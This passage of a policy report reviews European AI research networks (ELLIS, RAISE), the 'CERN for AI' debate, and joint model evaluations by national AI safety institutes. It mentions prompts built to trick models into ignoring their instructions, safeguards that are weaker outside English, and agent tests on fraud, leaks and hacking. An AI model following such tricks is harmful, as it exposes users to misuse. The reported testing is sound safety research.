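ELLIS cites joint papers as evidence that its members collaborate across countries. In 2025, members from different countries co-wrote about 1,590 papers. A doctoral student in Tübingen counted them by matching members' names against papers on a preprint server. The count covers an estimated 80% of the joint work, includes papers that no journal or conference has reviewed, and may contain errors where people share a name.

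Even with a better count, the main problem is that European machine-learning researchers were already writing papers together before ELLIS existed. Membership grew from 274 in 2019 to 1,942 in 2025, so papers that once counted as ordinary international collaboration now count as joint ELLIS papers. ELLIS also favours applicants who already work with its members. To measure its effect, it would have to compare how often the same researchers worked together before and after they joined, preferably with similar researchers who never joined as a control group.

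Some projects do have a clear connection to the network. In 2024 members of the programme on language processing met for a workshop at Oberwolfach, a mathematics centre in Germany. Their discussions led to a study of whether AI models can replace people as judges of computer-written text. Twenty researchers from 11 European institutions wrote the paper, and its first author was an ELLIS doctoral student in Amsterdam who did an exchange in Leuven. ELLIS set out to provide workshops and exchanges like these, but one success does not show how often they work.

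The doctoral exchanges are stronger evidence, because the programme requires them. About 367 of the 437 people in the programme are on the academic track. If each spends the minimum of six months with a supervisor in another country, they will spend more than 180 years abroad in total. Some would have gone anyway, especially those who already had a strong publication record when a member nominated them, but few universities require this of their students.

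It is harder to judge whether ELLIS has achieved its founders' main purpose, keeping researchers in Europe. The programme had produced only 58 graduates by the end of 2025, and many will have finished too recently to have settled. ELLIS could ask its members whether they have considered leaving, as Canada's evaluators asked their chairs, and trace where its graduates went, as EMBL's researchers did with former students. Its large share of papers at leading conferences, 12.9% at NeurIPS in 2025, shows that its members are productive, but not that they would have left without it.

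ELLIS has been a useful base for joint applications to the European Union. In 2020 it won €12 million for a network of research centres. ELLIS's *ELSA Expands* describes a separate network on safe and secure AI that recently admitted 15 institutions with ties to ELLIS. Organisers who want to start a project in several countries can find partners in ELLIS whose work other researchers have already reviewed.

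### A label on existing groups?

A sceptic could argue that ELLIS mostly puts a new name on successful departments. A university can form a unit from its existing professors and money. It must then use the ELLIS name in its publicity, and its papers add to the network's totals. Oxford and ETH Zurich were leading centres of machine learning before they joined, and would presumably have remained so without ELLIS.

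The ELLIS name comes with obligations. ELLIS expects each research leader in a new unit to supervise at least one of its doctoral students, and members must review applications from other countries. Units also have to show joint work with the rest of the network when they apply for renewal. If ELLIS enforces these conditions, a department that only changed its website would have trouble meeting them.

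A unit can also introduce researchers who live near each other. *Advancing European AI research and cross institutional collaboration*, which announces the Danish unit's expansion, quotes a supporter who says machine learning has grown so fast that researchers in Denmark have not had time to get to know new colleagues. The supporter expects a national unit to help.

The objection is weakest where ELLIS led to something new. The unit in Alicante, Spain, is a foundation set up to be an ELLIS unit, with the backing of the Valencian region. It studies the effects of AI on people and society. It has also played a large part in running ELLIS and has supplied both the society's vice-president and its chief operating officer. The unit is tiny, with one listed member at the end of 2025, compared with 42 in Paris.

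## 2024 to 2026: the argument over one site or many for a European AI institute

ELLIS had asked national governments for a treaty laboratory and did not get one. From 2024 the argument moved to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can fund research without a new treaty. Both sides used the phrase "CERN for AI", but the Commission's scientific advisers proposed an institute spread over many sites, while some leading AI researchers wanted a large central one.

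The disagreement predated 2024. In a 2020 white paper, the Commission had suggested a "lighthouse centre" for AI that would host the best researchers, because no European centre was large enough to compete with the world's leading institutes. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* reported that researchers were already divided over the idea.

### The advisers' distributed institute

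The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) proposed an institute with many sites. The group's seven members at the time included a plant biologist, a geographer and a historian of Christianity. Two commissioners received the advice on 15 April 2024, according to European Interest's *A new European institute for AI in science*. The commissioners had asked how to speed up the responsible use of AI in science, not how to build better AI.

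The advisers called their institute EDIRAS, the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science. It would give researchers at publicly funded, non-profit institutions:

- large amounts of computing power
- a lasting cloud service
- a store of carefully collected and checked data
- access to experts from other disciplines
- a unit that develops standards for using AI in research and trains scientists

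EDIRAS would work with existing bodies and add new "nodes" as needs changed. The advisers wanted it to support researchers in any field, especially fields where few people use AI, rather than pursue a single flagship goal. A separate funding council would give flexible grants, partly to make the scattered institute more cohesive and visible. CIFAR similarly uses money and meetings to hold its researchers together.

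The advisers observed that a big science project may have to stay in one place if it depends on a single physical instrument, but can otherwise be a network. This fits EMBL's history, since only its Hamburg and Grenoble sites needed a particular machine. The advisers had also found that many scholars, even top AI experts, knew little or nothing about how to use the computers and tools Europe already had, and a new campus would not solve that problem.

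The recommendation does not specify the budget, the number of nodes or who would employ the staff. EDIRAS could have become a single laboratory with several sites, like EMBL, or a loose network with a shared computing account.

### The case for a focal point

Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen University, objected on the day the advice came out. He is a founder of CAIRNE, the confederation of AI laboratories that published a rival to the ELLIS plan in 2018. *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* (Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni, 2024) quotes him as arguing that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point".

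Hoos wanted an institute for a different purpose than the advisers did. According to Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence*, he had already called for leading computer scientists to build a European AI model with billions of euros of public money. He compared this with the Manhattan Project.

Such a project needs a great deal of computing power in a few places. CLAIRE (2023), as CAIRNE was then called, said that leadership in AI required "massive, unified and AI-specific" computing infrastructure, and complained that European investment had been too small and lacked focus. The technical argument is sound for training a large model, but it does not settle where the researchers should work.

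Hoos and his CAIRNE colleague Morten Irgens wanted a publicly funded "home and focal point" for large-scale AI research that would have the same effect on researchers as CERN. Scientists go to CERN to work on large, coordinated projects, and when they return home they raise the standard of research in their own laboratories and beyond.

This plan is less centralised than it sounds. CAIRNE's members work in many countries, and its 2018 proposal had a central facility without permanent scientific staff. Most researchers would presumably have kept their posts at home and visited. Physicists travel to CERN because the accelerator is there, but AI researchers would need another reason to make the trip, such as colleagues they could not easily meet elsewhere or models too sensitive to study remotely.

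### The advisers' reply

Three of the advisers answered Hoos on 9 May 2024. They acknowledged that they "did not find any consensus on this issue among scientists" when they prepared their advice, but they still thought there were good reasons to prefer a distributed institute.

Their main reason was that AI could help every discipline, so universities and individual scholars across Europe should have fair access to the new computing power. This is a better argument for shared access than for many sites. A central institute could let a historian in Tallinn use its computers remotely, though local staff might be better at helping a beginner.

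They also feared that a prominent centre would draw the best people away from universities and companies, and that governments would then need other policies to spread them out again. EMBL's nine-year rule partly addresses this fear, and short visits like those Irgens and Hoos described would too.

Grobert and colleagues cited as evidence the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, which is based in London. A review panel had called its centralised governance "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole research community, and had recommended a more diverse board. The advisers warned Europe not to repeat the mistake of a "monolithic" institute.

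The Turing example is weaker than they suggest, because the panel's complaint, as they quote it, was about who made the decisions. A distributed institute can have a narrow board, and a single-site institute can have a broad one, as CERN does with delegates from every member state. The Turing case is a good argument for sharing control, but it is little help in deciding how many sites an institute should have.

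### One talent hub and several computing sites

The most detailed plan for a central institute came from the International Center for Future Generations, now the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. In its 2024 proposal, Juijn and colleagues recommended a single hub for researchers and one to five separate campuses for computers. They rejected spreading the researchers across several sites because experienced AI researchers are so scarce that several institutes or teams would compete for them. They accepted that spreading them out would bring more diverse opinions, wider access and more experimentation.

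The hub would need good transport, local talent and a city where foreigners could settle easily. The computing campuses would need space, reliable clean electricity and fast connections. The proposal's three-year cost estimate shows how much would go to the hub and how much to the campuses.

| Item | Cost | Where most of it would be spent |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | Computing campuses |
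| Data-centre buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | Computing campuses |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | Computing campuses |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | Computing campuses |
| 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion | Talent hub |
| Maintenance, governance and other operations | €1 billion | Both |

Computing would take about €26 billion of the €31.5 billion, or 83%. If the campuses were in five countries, most of the spending would be outside the country that hosted the researchers. Governments could therefore share more of the spending than the phrase "single hub" suggests. However, a data centre brings fewer research jobs than a laboratory, so a ministry might value hosting one less.

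Juijn and colleagues blamed difficult political compromises for Europe's habit of spreading AI money thinly. Their example was ALT-EDIC, in which 16 member states planned to train models in their own languages with a total budget of under €100 million. That is about €6 million per country, far too little to train a competitive general model. The example shows the danger of dividing a small budget, but the whole sum would also have been too small at one site.

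In early 2025 the think tank CFG published *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for how the institution would work. Its mission would be to develop "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind today's chatbots, can handle many kinds of task.

The work would cover four areas: basic research on how AI systems work and how to make them reliable, building large models, applications, and hardware. The basic research would include interpretability and designing systems with mathematically provable limits on their behaviour. CFG wanted at least 25% of spending on computing and staff to go to basic research, because the money might otherwise go to projects with quicker results. If the same share applied to the whole budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, basic research would get €7.5 billion to €8.75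 billion. By comparison, the AI Security Institute in London has £66 million a year. A much smaller laboratory could also reserve a minimum share for basic research if its funders wanted commercial products as well.

CFG's plan divides research between the institution's own teams and outsiders. It borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. ARPA's programme directors choose ambitious goals and fund people elsewhere to pursue them, instead of building up a large permanent staff. Under the plan, programme directors would fund universities and companies in the same way, while in-house teams would handle work that needed strict security or constant exchange of ideas. Researchers who would not move to the hub could still take part, and the sensitive work would stay in one organisation.

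Member countries would have ultimate control through a board of representatives. One expert board would check that the work stayed true to the mission, and another would advise on building and releasing large systems. Membership would start with EU and neighbouring EEA states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

CFG chose a Joint Undertaking as the institution's legal form. The EU can create these research partnerships under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and already uses one, EuroHPC, to run its shared supercomputers. National parliaments would not have to ratify a new treaty, so the institution could start sooner than EMBL did, but it would be less independent of the EU than an organisation with its own treaty.

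### What the treaty laboratories offered

In June 2025 four treaty laboratories, CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL, responded to a Commission consultation with *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), which proposed a council to set the overall direction and a small number of "Centres of Excellence" to do the work. ESO is Europe's organisation for ground-based astronomy, and ILL is the neutron laboratory next to EMBL's Grenoble site.

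Some of the new centres could be inside the existing laboratories. Each centre would have a focused research programme, services and training, and would work with groups such as CAIRNE and ELLIS. The four laboratories offered their experience of running international research and bringing scientists together, their training schemes, and their methods for sharing data and publishing results openly. They said they could also help divide time on the EU's new AI computers fairly among researchers in different fields.

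CERN was supporting a federation of centres while Hoos and Irgens were using its name to argue for concentration. The four laboratories regarded the "CERN for AI" as a way for countries to work together, and said a federation could extend that cooperation across Europe. They were well placed to judge what makes such cooperation last, but they had an interest in the outcome because they might host the new centres and receive money for them.

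Their paper proposes neither a new treaty nor a budget. Using existing laboratories would give the centres staff, buildings and administration from the start, but it would also tie AI research to organisations created for physics, biology or astronomy. That arrangement is better suited to a programme on AI for science than to a laboratory that tests commercial AI models. The paper's commitment to open results would also need exceptions for dangerous findings.

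### The Commission's virtual institute

In October 2025, the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a "virtual institute" that would pool computing, data, researchers and funding. RAISE would support both research on AI itself and the use of AI in other sciences. The Commission said that the advisers' work had informed the strategy, and RAISE is much closer to EDIRAS than to the single centre Hoos wanted.

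RAISE has no campus. Its pilot phase consists mainly of grants to groups of institutions, whose researchers stay with their current employers. Some of these groups are "thematic networks" of laboratories that use AI in a single scientific subject, such as materials science. CORDIS's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, the call for applications, requires at least half the members of each network to have a record of developing new AI methods for research. Laboratories that work on AI itself have a separate network.

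The European Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025), the pilot had €107 million, of which €75 million was for research networks and doctoral training. Another €600 million from the EU's research programme would buy researchers time on "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres the EU plans to support.

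The pilot's €107 million is less than EMBL's members paid in ordinary contributions in 2025 alone. CFG's plan would cost about 300 times as much as the pilot, mostly because of computers. RAISE does not have to buy its own computers, but the pilot's budget is still too small to fund a large institute.

The network for AI laboratories is the part of RAISE that most resembles an institute. CORDIS's *Apply AI* describes a group of leading institutions that would act as a distributed "European AI Institute". They would set shared five-year goals, run joint projects, and jointly supervise doctoral students and postdocs. Each institution must have its own legal structure, dedicated facilities and many AI research teams, or be a larger institution with a branch that meets these conditions. The group must invite other laboratories and individual experts to work with it in its first year.

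ELLIS already does several of these things, including joint supervision and research programmes across borders. Under the call, applicants are to cooperate with existing networks of excellence, a kind of EU project that ELLIS has experience with, but the call does not name ELLIS or give it a formal role. reflecta's *Apply AI*, a listing in a German grants guide, puts the funding at €17 million. That would cover the minimum budgets of 11 ELLIS units for one year, so the new network will depend heavily on its members' existing resources.

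The Commission plans a governance structure that represents AI researchers, scientists who use AI, member states and companies. An academic board would give scientific advice. A temporary secretariat coordinates the parts of the pilot. It has even less control over researchers than Canada's CIFAR, which at least approves each chair.

### "Fall far short"

The Commission had encouraged people to expect something bigger. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), published on EURAXESS, an official EU website for researchers, described RAISE as a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI".

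In an article from about February 2026, Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of "playing with words" and wrote that its initiatives "fall far short of what is needed". They dismissed the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers, and the AI for science plan as largely a bundle of research grants. They named six features that they believe made CERN successful:

- a treaty between governments
- independence from companies, single countries and bodies such as the Commission, with only public money
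- a scientific and a political delegate from each member
- large, stable funding over a long period
- people, money and equipment in one place
- scientists who visit from all over Europe and take what they learn home

RAISE has little of this. It plans fellowships and exchanges, which would serve the last purpose, but it has no treaty or main site, and the Commission controls its funding. The criticism fairly describes what the Commission has built. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by CESAER, an association of technical universities, presents the alternative as one European research centre with long-term public support.

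Only one of the six features requires a single main site. EMBL has six sites, yet it also has a treaty, five-year funding plans, a council with up to two delegates per member, and a steady turnover of scientists. It accepts some outside grants and donations, so it does not fully meet the condition about public money, but its independence is well protected. Hoos and Irgens therefore make a strong case that a lasting AI institute needs more than grants from the Commission. They base their case for a single location on the claim that concentration creates the critical mass for hard technical problems. CERN is a poor test of that claim because its accelerators could not have been divided between six cities.

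### Scientific reasons and national shares

Hoos and the advisers disagreed partly because they wanted different institutes, and each side could be right about the one it had in mind. A team that trains a very large model needs thousands of chips close together and engineers who can solve problems quickly, while a service for biologists, linguists and climate scientists needs to reach them where they work.

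Arguments about research quality support both sides. Fast connections between chips favour a few large computing sites, and strict security is easier to maintain in one place. Having several sites makes contact with many disciplines easier. The scarcity of experienced researchers favours a main hub if enough of them will move there; otherwise it favours several sites.

Other reasons mainly concern how countries share the benefits. A government may want a node or a seat on the board to justify its contribution or to stop its best professors from leaving. These are legitimate concerns, and an institute that ignores them may never find the money to open. But a board seat, computing time or visiting posts can meet some of them without a new laboratory. EMBL has 24 member states that do not host a site.

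Hoos and Irgens stress European sovereignty, which is a reason for European countries to build something together and reduce their dependence on American companies, but does not explain why the researchers should work in one city.

Both sides argued largely from famous examples. A comparison of similar research teams at single-site and distributed institutes would have been more useful, particularly one that measured how quickly they hired and finished joint projects. Without such a comparison, the claim that a main site produces better AI research remains plausible but untested.

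### Where RAISE stands in late 2026

RAISE is still a pilot. The SCIANCE project began in January 2026 to test how RAISE's secretariat should work. According to OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026), SCIANCE takes a bottom-up approach and covers five areas, from fundamental physics to the social sciences and humanities. According to CORDIS, the project's tasks include a long-term research agenda, a training academy and a plan for improving research facilities.

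The Commission invited scientists to apply for RAISE's academic board only in June, when RAISE had been running for seven months. Applications were due by 4 September, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

In October the Commission opened the RAISE Hub, a website that collects information and resources, along with an online forum and an observatory. It also asked companies and foundations for contributions, which can include computing, data, training and access to advanced AI models. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first to make pledges. Mistral and CERN also announced that they would build a large AI model for physics.

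Donated model access could help scientists who could not otherwise afford it. It is a weaker basis for judging whether the models are safe, because a company could withdraw the access or set conditions on it. Hoos and Irgens wanted only public money, partly to protect decisions from private interests.

Six days after the Hub opened, Chiang Jurado (2026), in *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy*, described RAISE as still "strongly focused on bottom-up engagement" to learn what researchers need. The Hub had just accepted her project into its registry of good practice. The project lets scientists in any field analyse images with AI without powerful computers of their own, which is the kind of help the advisers wanted EDIRAS to provide.

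RAISE could still gain a stronger centre. CFG has urged the Commission to balance centralised and decentralised work within it, and the Commission intends to develop RAISE's governance and shared resources under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

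## 2023 to 2026: AI safety research already shared between institutes and countries

RAISE mainly helps scientists use AI. Governments have set up other bodies to study AI safety, starting with Britain, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By the end of 2024, Canada had an institute that pays for safety research in several cities, and nine countries and the European Union had formed a network to test models together. Both give direct evidence of what happens when AI safety researchers in different places try to work together, although neither is a joint laboratory.

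### Canada's safety institute

The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and divided the institute's research in two. It gave CIFAR C$27 million to run an independent programme, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). The government directs the rest of the research itself, partly through its own research organisation, the National Research Council.

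CIFAR's independence in the programme is not entirely clear. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call for proposals, describes the programme as leading research independently. But according to CIFAR's overview of the national AI strategy, the federal department ISED leads the programme and CIFAR administers it.

The three AI institutes take part mainly through their researchers. The programme's co-directors are Catherine Régis of Mila and Nicolas Papernot of the Vector Institute. A research council advises CIFAR, and its members come from CIFAR, the National Research Council and the wider AI community. When CIFAR advertised for outside members, the role involved monthly Zoom meetings and a small annual honorarium, so this part of the coordination costs very little.

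CIFAR had announced four rounds of funding by March 2026.

| Announced | Projects | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten catalyst grants | C$100,000 each for one year |
| November 2025 | Two "solution networks" | C$700,000 each |
| February 2026 | Four projects in the British-led Alignment Project | C$1 million in all |
| March 2026 | Eight projects on AI's effects on society | Just over C$1 million in all |

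These come to about C$4.4 million, a sixth of CIFAR's budget for the programme.

*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten projects, which cover many subjects. Yoshua Bengio at Mila is developing a guardrail that would monitor AI agents. Gillian Hadfield at Vector is using debates between AI systems to improve their reasoning about social norms. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, also at Vector, is designing safety systems for automated chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like the black box on an aircraft.

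Mila researchers are involved in five of the ten projects, and Amii and Vector researchers in three each. In the only project that joins two of the institutes, researchers at Mila and Amii are working out how to check the safety of AI in robots, coding tools and self-driving cars. Six projects have a single named leader. The safety grants produced few links between cities. They evidently did not require new partnerships between institutions, as CIFAR's ordinary catalyst grants do.

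The solution networks are larger and bring in universities outside the three institutes. According to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*, researchers at York and Brock universities lead the network on AI systems' bias against dialects. Researchers at Toronto, Waterloo and York lead the other, on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence. In the March 2026 round, CIFAR supported work on subjects such as Indigenous control of data and certifying AI for professional jobs.

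The Alignment Project, a British-led international programme of alignment research, is the most useful example for an international lab. Canada joined by funding Canadian teams, each of which receives up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Canada's wider AI strategy had no money for international work, and this arrangement supplied a little without a treaty or a common budget. Under it, if a country stops paying, the project loses only that country's researchers.

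The programme has concentrated on risks that are already visible. Its co-directors said they would not initially focus on the possibility that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The first ten grants were for only one year, so they are better suited to research than to regular testing.

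In June 2026 the government pledged C$50 million to the institute, almost twice CIFAR's original budget for the programme. BetaKit reported the pledge but not how it would be split between CIFAR and the government's own projects.

### A network of ten members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, hosted by the US Departments of Commerce and State. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement*, they agreed to cooperate on research, testing and guidance "in line with our mandates", so each institute still answers to its own government.

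After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety". Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement does not mention a permanent secretariat or give Britain any authority over the other members' staff.

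Some outside experts wanted the network to have a stronger centre. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, recommended a secretariat with a few permanent staff and three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would make the decisions, and newer ones would contribute through working groups.

### One model and three different scores

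For the first joint test, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They chose easy public tests to find out whether they could get the same results. The table gives the scores from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

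| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three institutes exchanged code and records of the model's answers and found two causes: their software picked out the final answer in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write while working it out. Once they had corrected both differences, the scores were within two points.

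The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The other two teams used basic instructions, and the British score was more than nine points below the American one. The teams had chosen to put different amounts of effort into getting the best out of the model, and none of them had made a mistake.

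In a test for dangerous abilities, that choice could determine whether a model appears safe. A distributed lab would need a common rule on how hard each site should try, as well as common software. The institutes met every week during the pilot, and they could trace the first problem only because they showed each other their code.

### The same questions in ten languages

The network's second exercise ran until February 2025 and tested two more open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members produced more than 6,000 new translations of test prompts. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copying protected work. Others were designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and some were harmless.

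Singapore ran the tests in every language, which avoided most of the technical differences that had affected the pilot. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Another AI model judged the answers, and people at the member institutes checked its judgments.

The human judges found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, especially when prompts tried to trick the model. The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often accepted answers that gave harmful information after an opening warning.

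Local circumstances affected the results even though one institute ran the tests. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, and a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was pointless because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. French and English judges sometimes disagreed about whether similar answers gave enough detail to be dangerous. A Korean reviewer judged the same answer differently the second time.

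Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, rather than from these disagreements. But most languages had few reviewers (Telugu had one), and the published results come from a single run in each language.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cyber-attacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

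Singapore's team gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were innocent but contained traps, such as a request to publish a file of social media posts, one of which included a password. The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, well below the scores for conversation in the second exercise.

Part of the gap may reflect incompetence, because an agent also failed if it could not complete an innocent task. In English, this happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks. The members also had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools along with the tasks, and a tool could stop working if someone changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. Two sites could therefore report different safety scores because of a translation error.

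The AI judges were also less reliable than in the conversation tests. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. In the second exercise, human judges could see the AI's verdicts while making their own, so this time Singapore kept the verdicts on a separate sheet.

In the cyber strand, three members (Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office) ran the models themselves. They first agreed on a common baseline of two sets of hacking puzzles, a set of tools, ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit on how much text the agent could process. Each then changed different settings. This is a sensible way to divide work between sites because the common baseline lets them compare the effects of those changes.

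The choice of puzzles affected the results most. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Making the models' choices more random reduced one model's success but not the other's.

Chance also had a large effect on the results. In the easier set of 79 puzzles, there were 45 that one model solved in some attempts but not in others, and 39 for the other model. Two sites that tried each puzzle once could easily disagree even if their methods were identical. Five attempts at each puzzle reduced the uncertainty considerably, and another five reduced it only a little more.

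Not all of these findings will apply to newer models. Seah and colleagues found almost no benefit in letting an agent process more than a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), but the AI Security Institute's newer agents did gain from more computation. A distributed lab would therefore have to recheck its shared settings regularly.

The pilot, the language tests and the cyber strand all used open models, so the institutes did not need a company's permission to hold copies or exchange records. Getting that permission is one of the hardest problems for an AI safety lab. With an unreleased model, the kind of debugging that saved the pilot might break a confidentiality agreement.

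### Who ran the models

Members contributed in very different ways. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to list what each of the ten members did in each of the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the exercises.

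Kenya's role grew in other ways. Its institute judged the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the third, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own methods. Adan and colleagues argue that this arrangement brought African risks into the tests but did not give Kenya the means to repeat them. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

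Canada's similar position suggests that national wealth does not fully explain the pattern, and the reports do not show whether either country wanted to run models. Having one site run everything is also a reasonable way to get consistent results, but it would be risky for a lab with several sites because the others could not check the main site's work or take over if it closed. Repeat runs like those Japan and Australia did in the second exercise are a compromise that needs few extra resources.

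Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by the whole network after July 2025, but smaller groups have continued joint testing. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and Korean institutes report on a joint test of whether agents leak information during 12 routine office tasks. They had noticed this problem in the third exercise.

The network presented its first document on best practice at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the document, which covers the problems the pilot exposed, including how to make settings and scoring comparable and how to get the best performance out of a model. Canada's institute argued in a related article that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold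 details that could help someone build a weapon.

### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Several authors want governments to go further and create a shared laboratory. Few of them discuss how many sites it should have.

Chatham House considers a body that would coordinate international research on AI safety, with its own data centres. The body might be able to negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single company can do. Chatham House suggests governing it through a council like CERN's, where each member state has one vote, partly to keep companies from gaining control. It does not specify a number of sites, but it observes that AI safety, which involves values and social effects as well as technology, may need "more dynamic, distributed initiatives" than particle physics.

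Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, proposes a much larger project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Companies and countries would combine their work in a single civilian effort to build the most advanced AI. They would start with secure chips and data centres, then agree on how to make AI safe, and only then build systems far more capable than people. A project with a long lead over its rivals could slow down when it found a problem.

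Brundage says the project could be "physically decentralized" but does not say how many sites it would have or who would govern it. His main reason for pooling staff is that the best safety and security engineers are scattered across competing organisations, so each helps only one of them. That is an argument for a common employer or shared research, neither of which requires everyone to move to the same city.

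Brundage also suggests testing a system in which no team knows all the project's technical secrets, so that one leak would do less damage. Separate sites could make this easier to enforce. But he worries that such secrecy would harm the project's culture and make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. It would also hinder the kind of exchanges that EMBL uses to keep its sites connected.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, compares a shared laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would race to build AI as capable as people. It draws lessons on procedures and decision-making from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses. It also discusses how the shared laboratory should protect its secrets and respond if it discovers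 a global threat.

The comparison with virus laboratories suggests limiting the most dangerous work to a few sites, since each additional site is another place where something could escape. It is less helpful for deciding how to run several sites as one institution, because most of the world's high-containment laboratories belong to separate national bodies.

### An inspectorate instead?

Proposals with different aims often share the name "CERN for AI". The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 proposals and three existing projects that had used it. Some proposals call for a public alternative to commercial laboratories, and others for an institute to test models, more computing power for Europe, or a joint project to build the most advanced AI.

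Critics object that these aims are incompatible. An institute that tests models needs companies to trust it with their secrets, and they are unlikely to do so if it is also building competing models. A testing institute could also work from a few small offices, while a project to build leading models needs enormous data centres. Governments could all support a "CERN for AI" and discover during negotiations that they had different institutions in mind.

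Some of these critics would prefer an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. They think the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of political will and enforcement rather than a lack of research, since a laboratory can publish a warning but cannot make a company stop. They want governments to agree first on limits that no developer may cross, and then create a body to verify compliance.

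This objection is serious if dangerous systems are only a few years away, because a new laboratory might take that long to open. It also applies to most of the plans for Europe, which would give researchers more resources but no power over companies.

Supporters of shared research reply that the two kinds of institution do different jobs. Chatham House argues that a laboratory could complement treaties and regulation by producing tests, auditing tools and data that companies have too little reason to pay for. It accepts that the IAEA may be a better model for some problems. Brundage would answer that nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it becomes more capable, so inspectors would have no established method to check companies against.

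The network's pilot supports this reply, because three well-equipped institutes initially got different scores when they tested the same model on school mathematics. A company facing a ban could reasonably challenge such a result, so inspectors would need better measurements before they could enforce a limit on dangerous abilities.

But national institutes are already working on those measurements, so the need for research does not by itself justify a new laboratory. An inspectorate's treaty could also require companies to provide access to unreleased models, which a laboratory would struggle to get.

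## At the end of 2026: which features would carry over to a distributed AI safety lab

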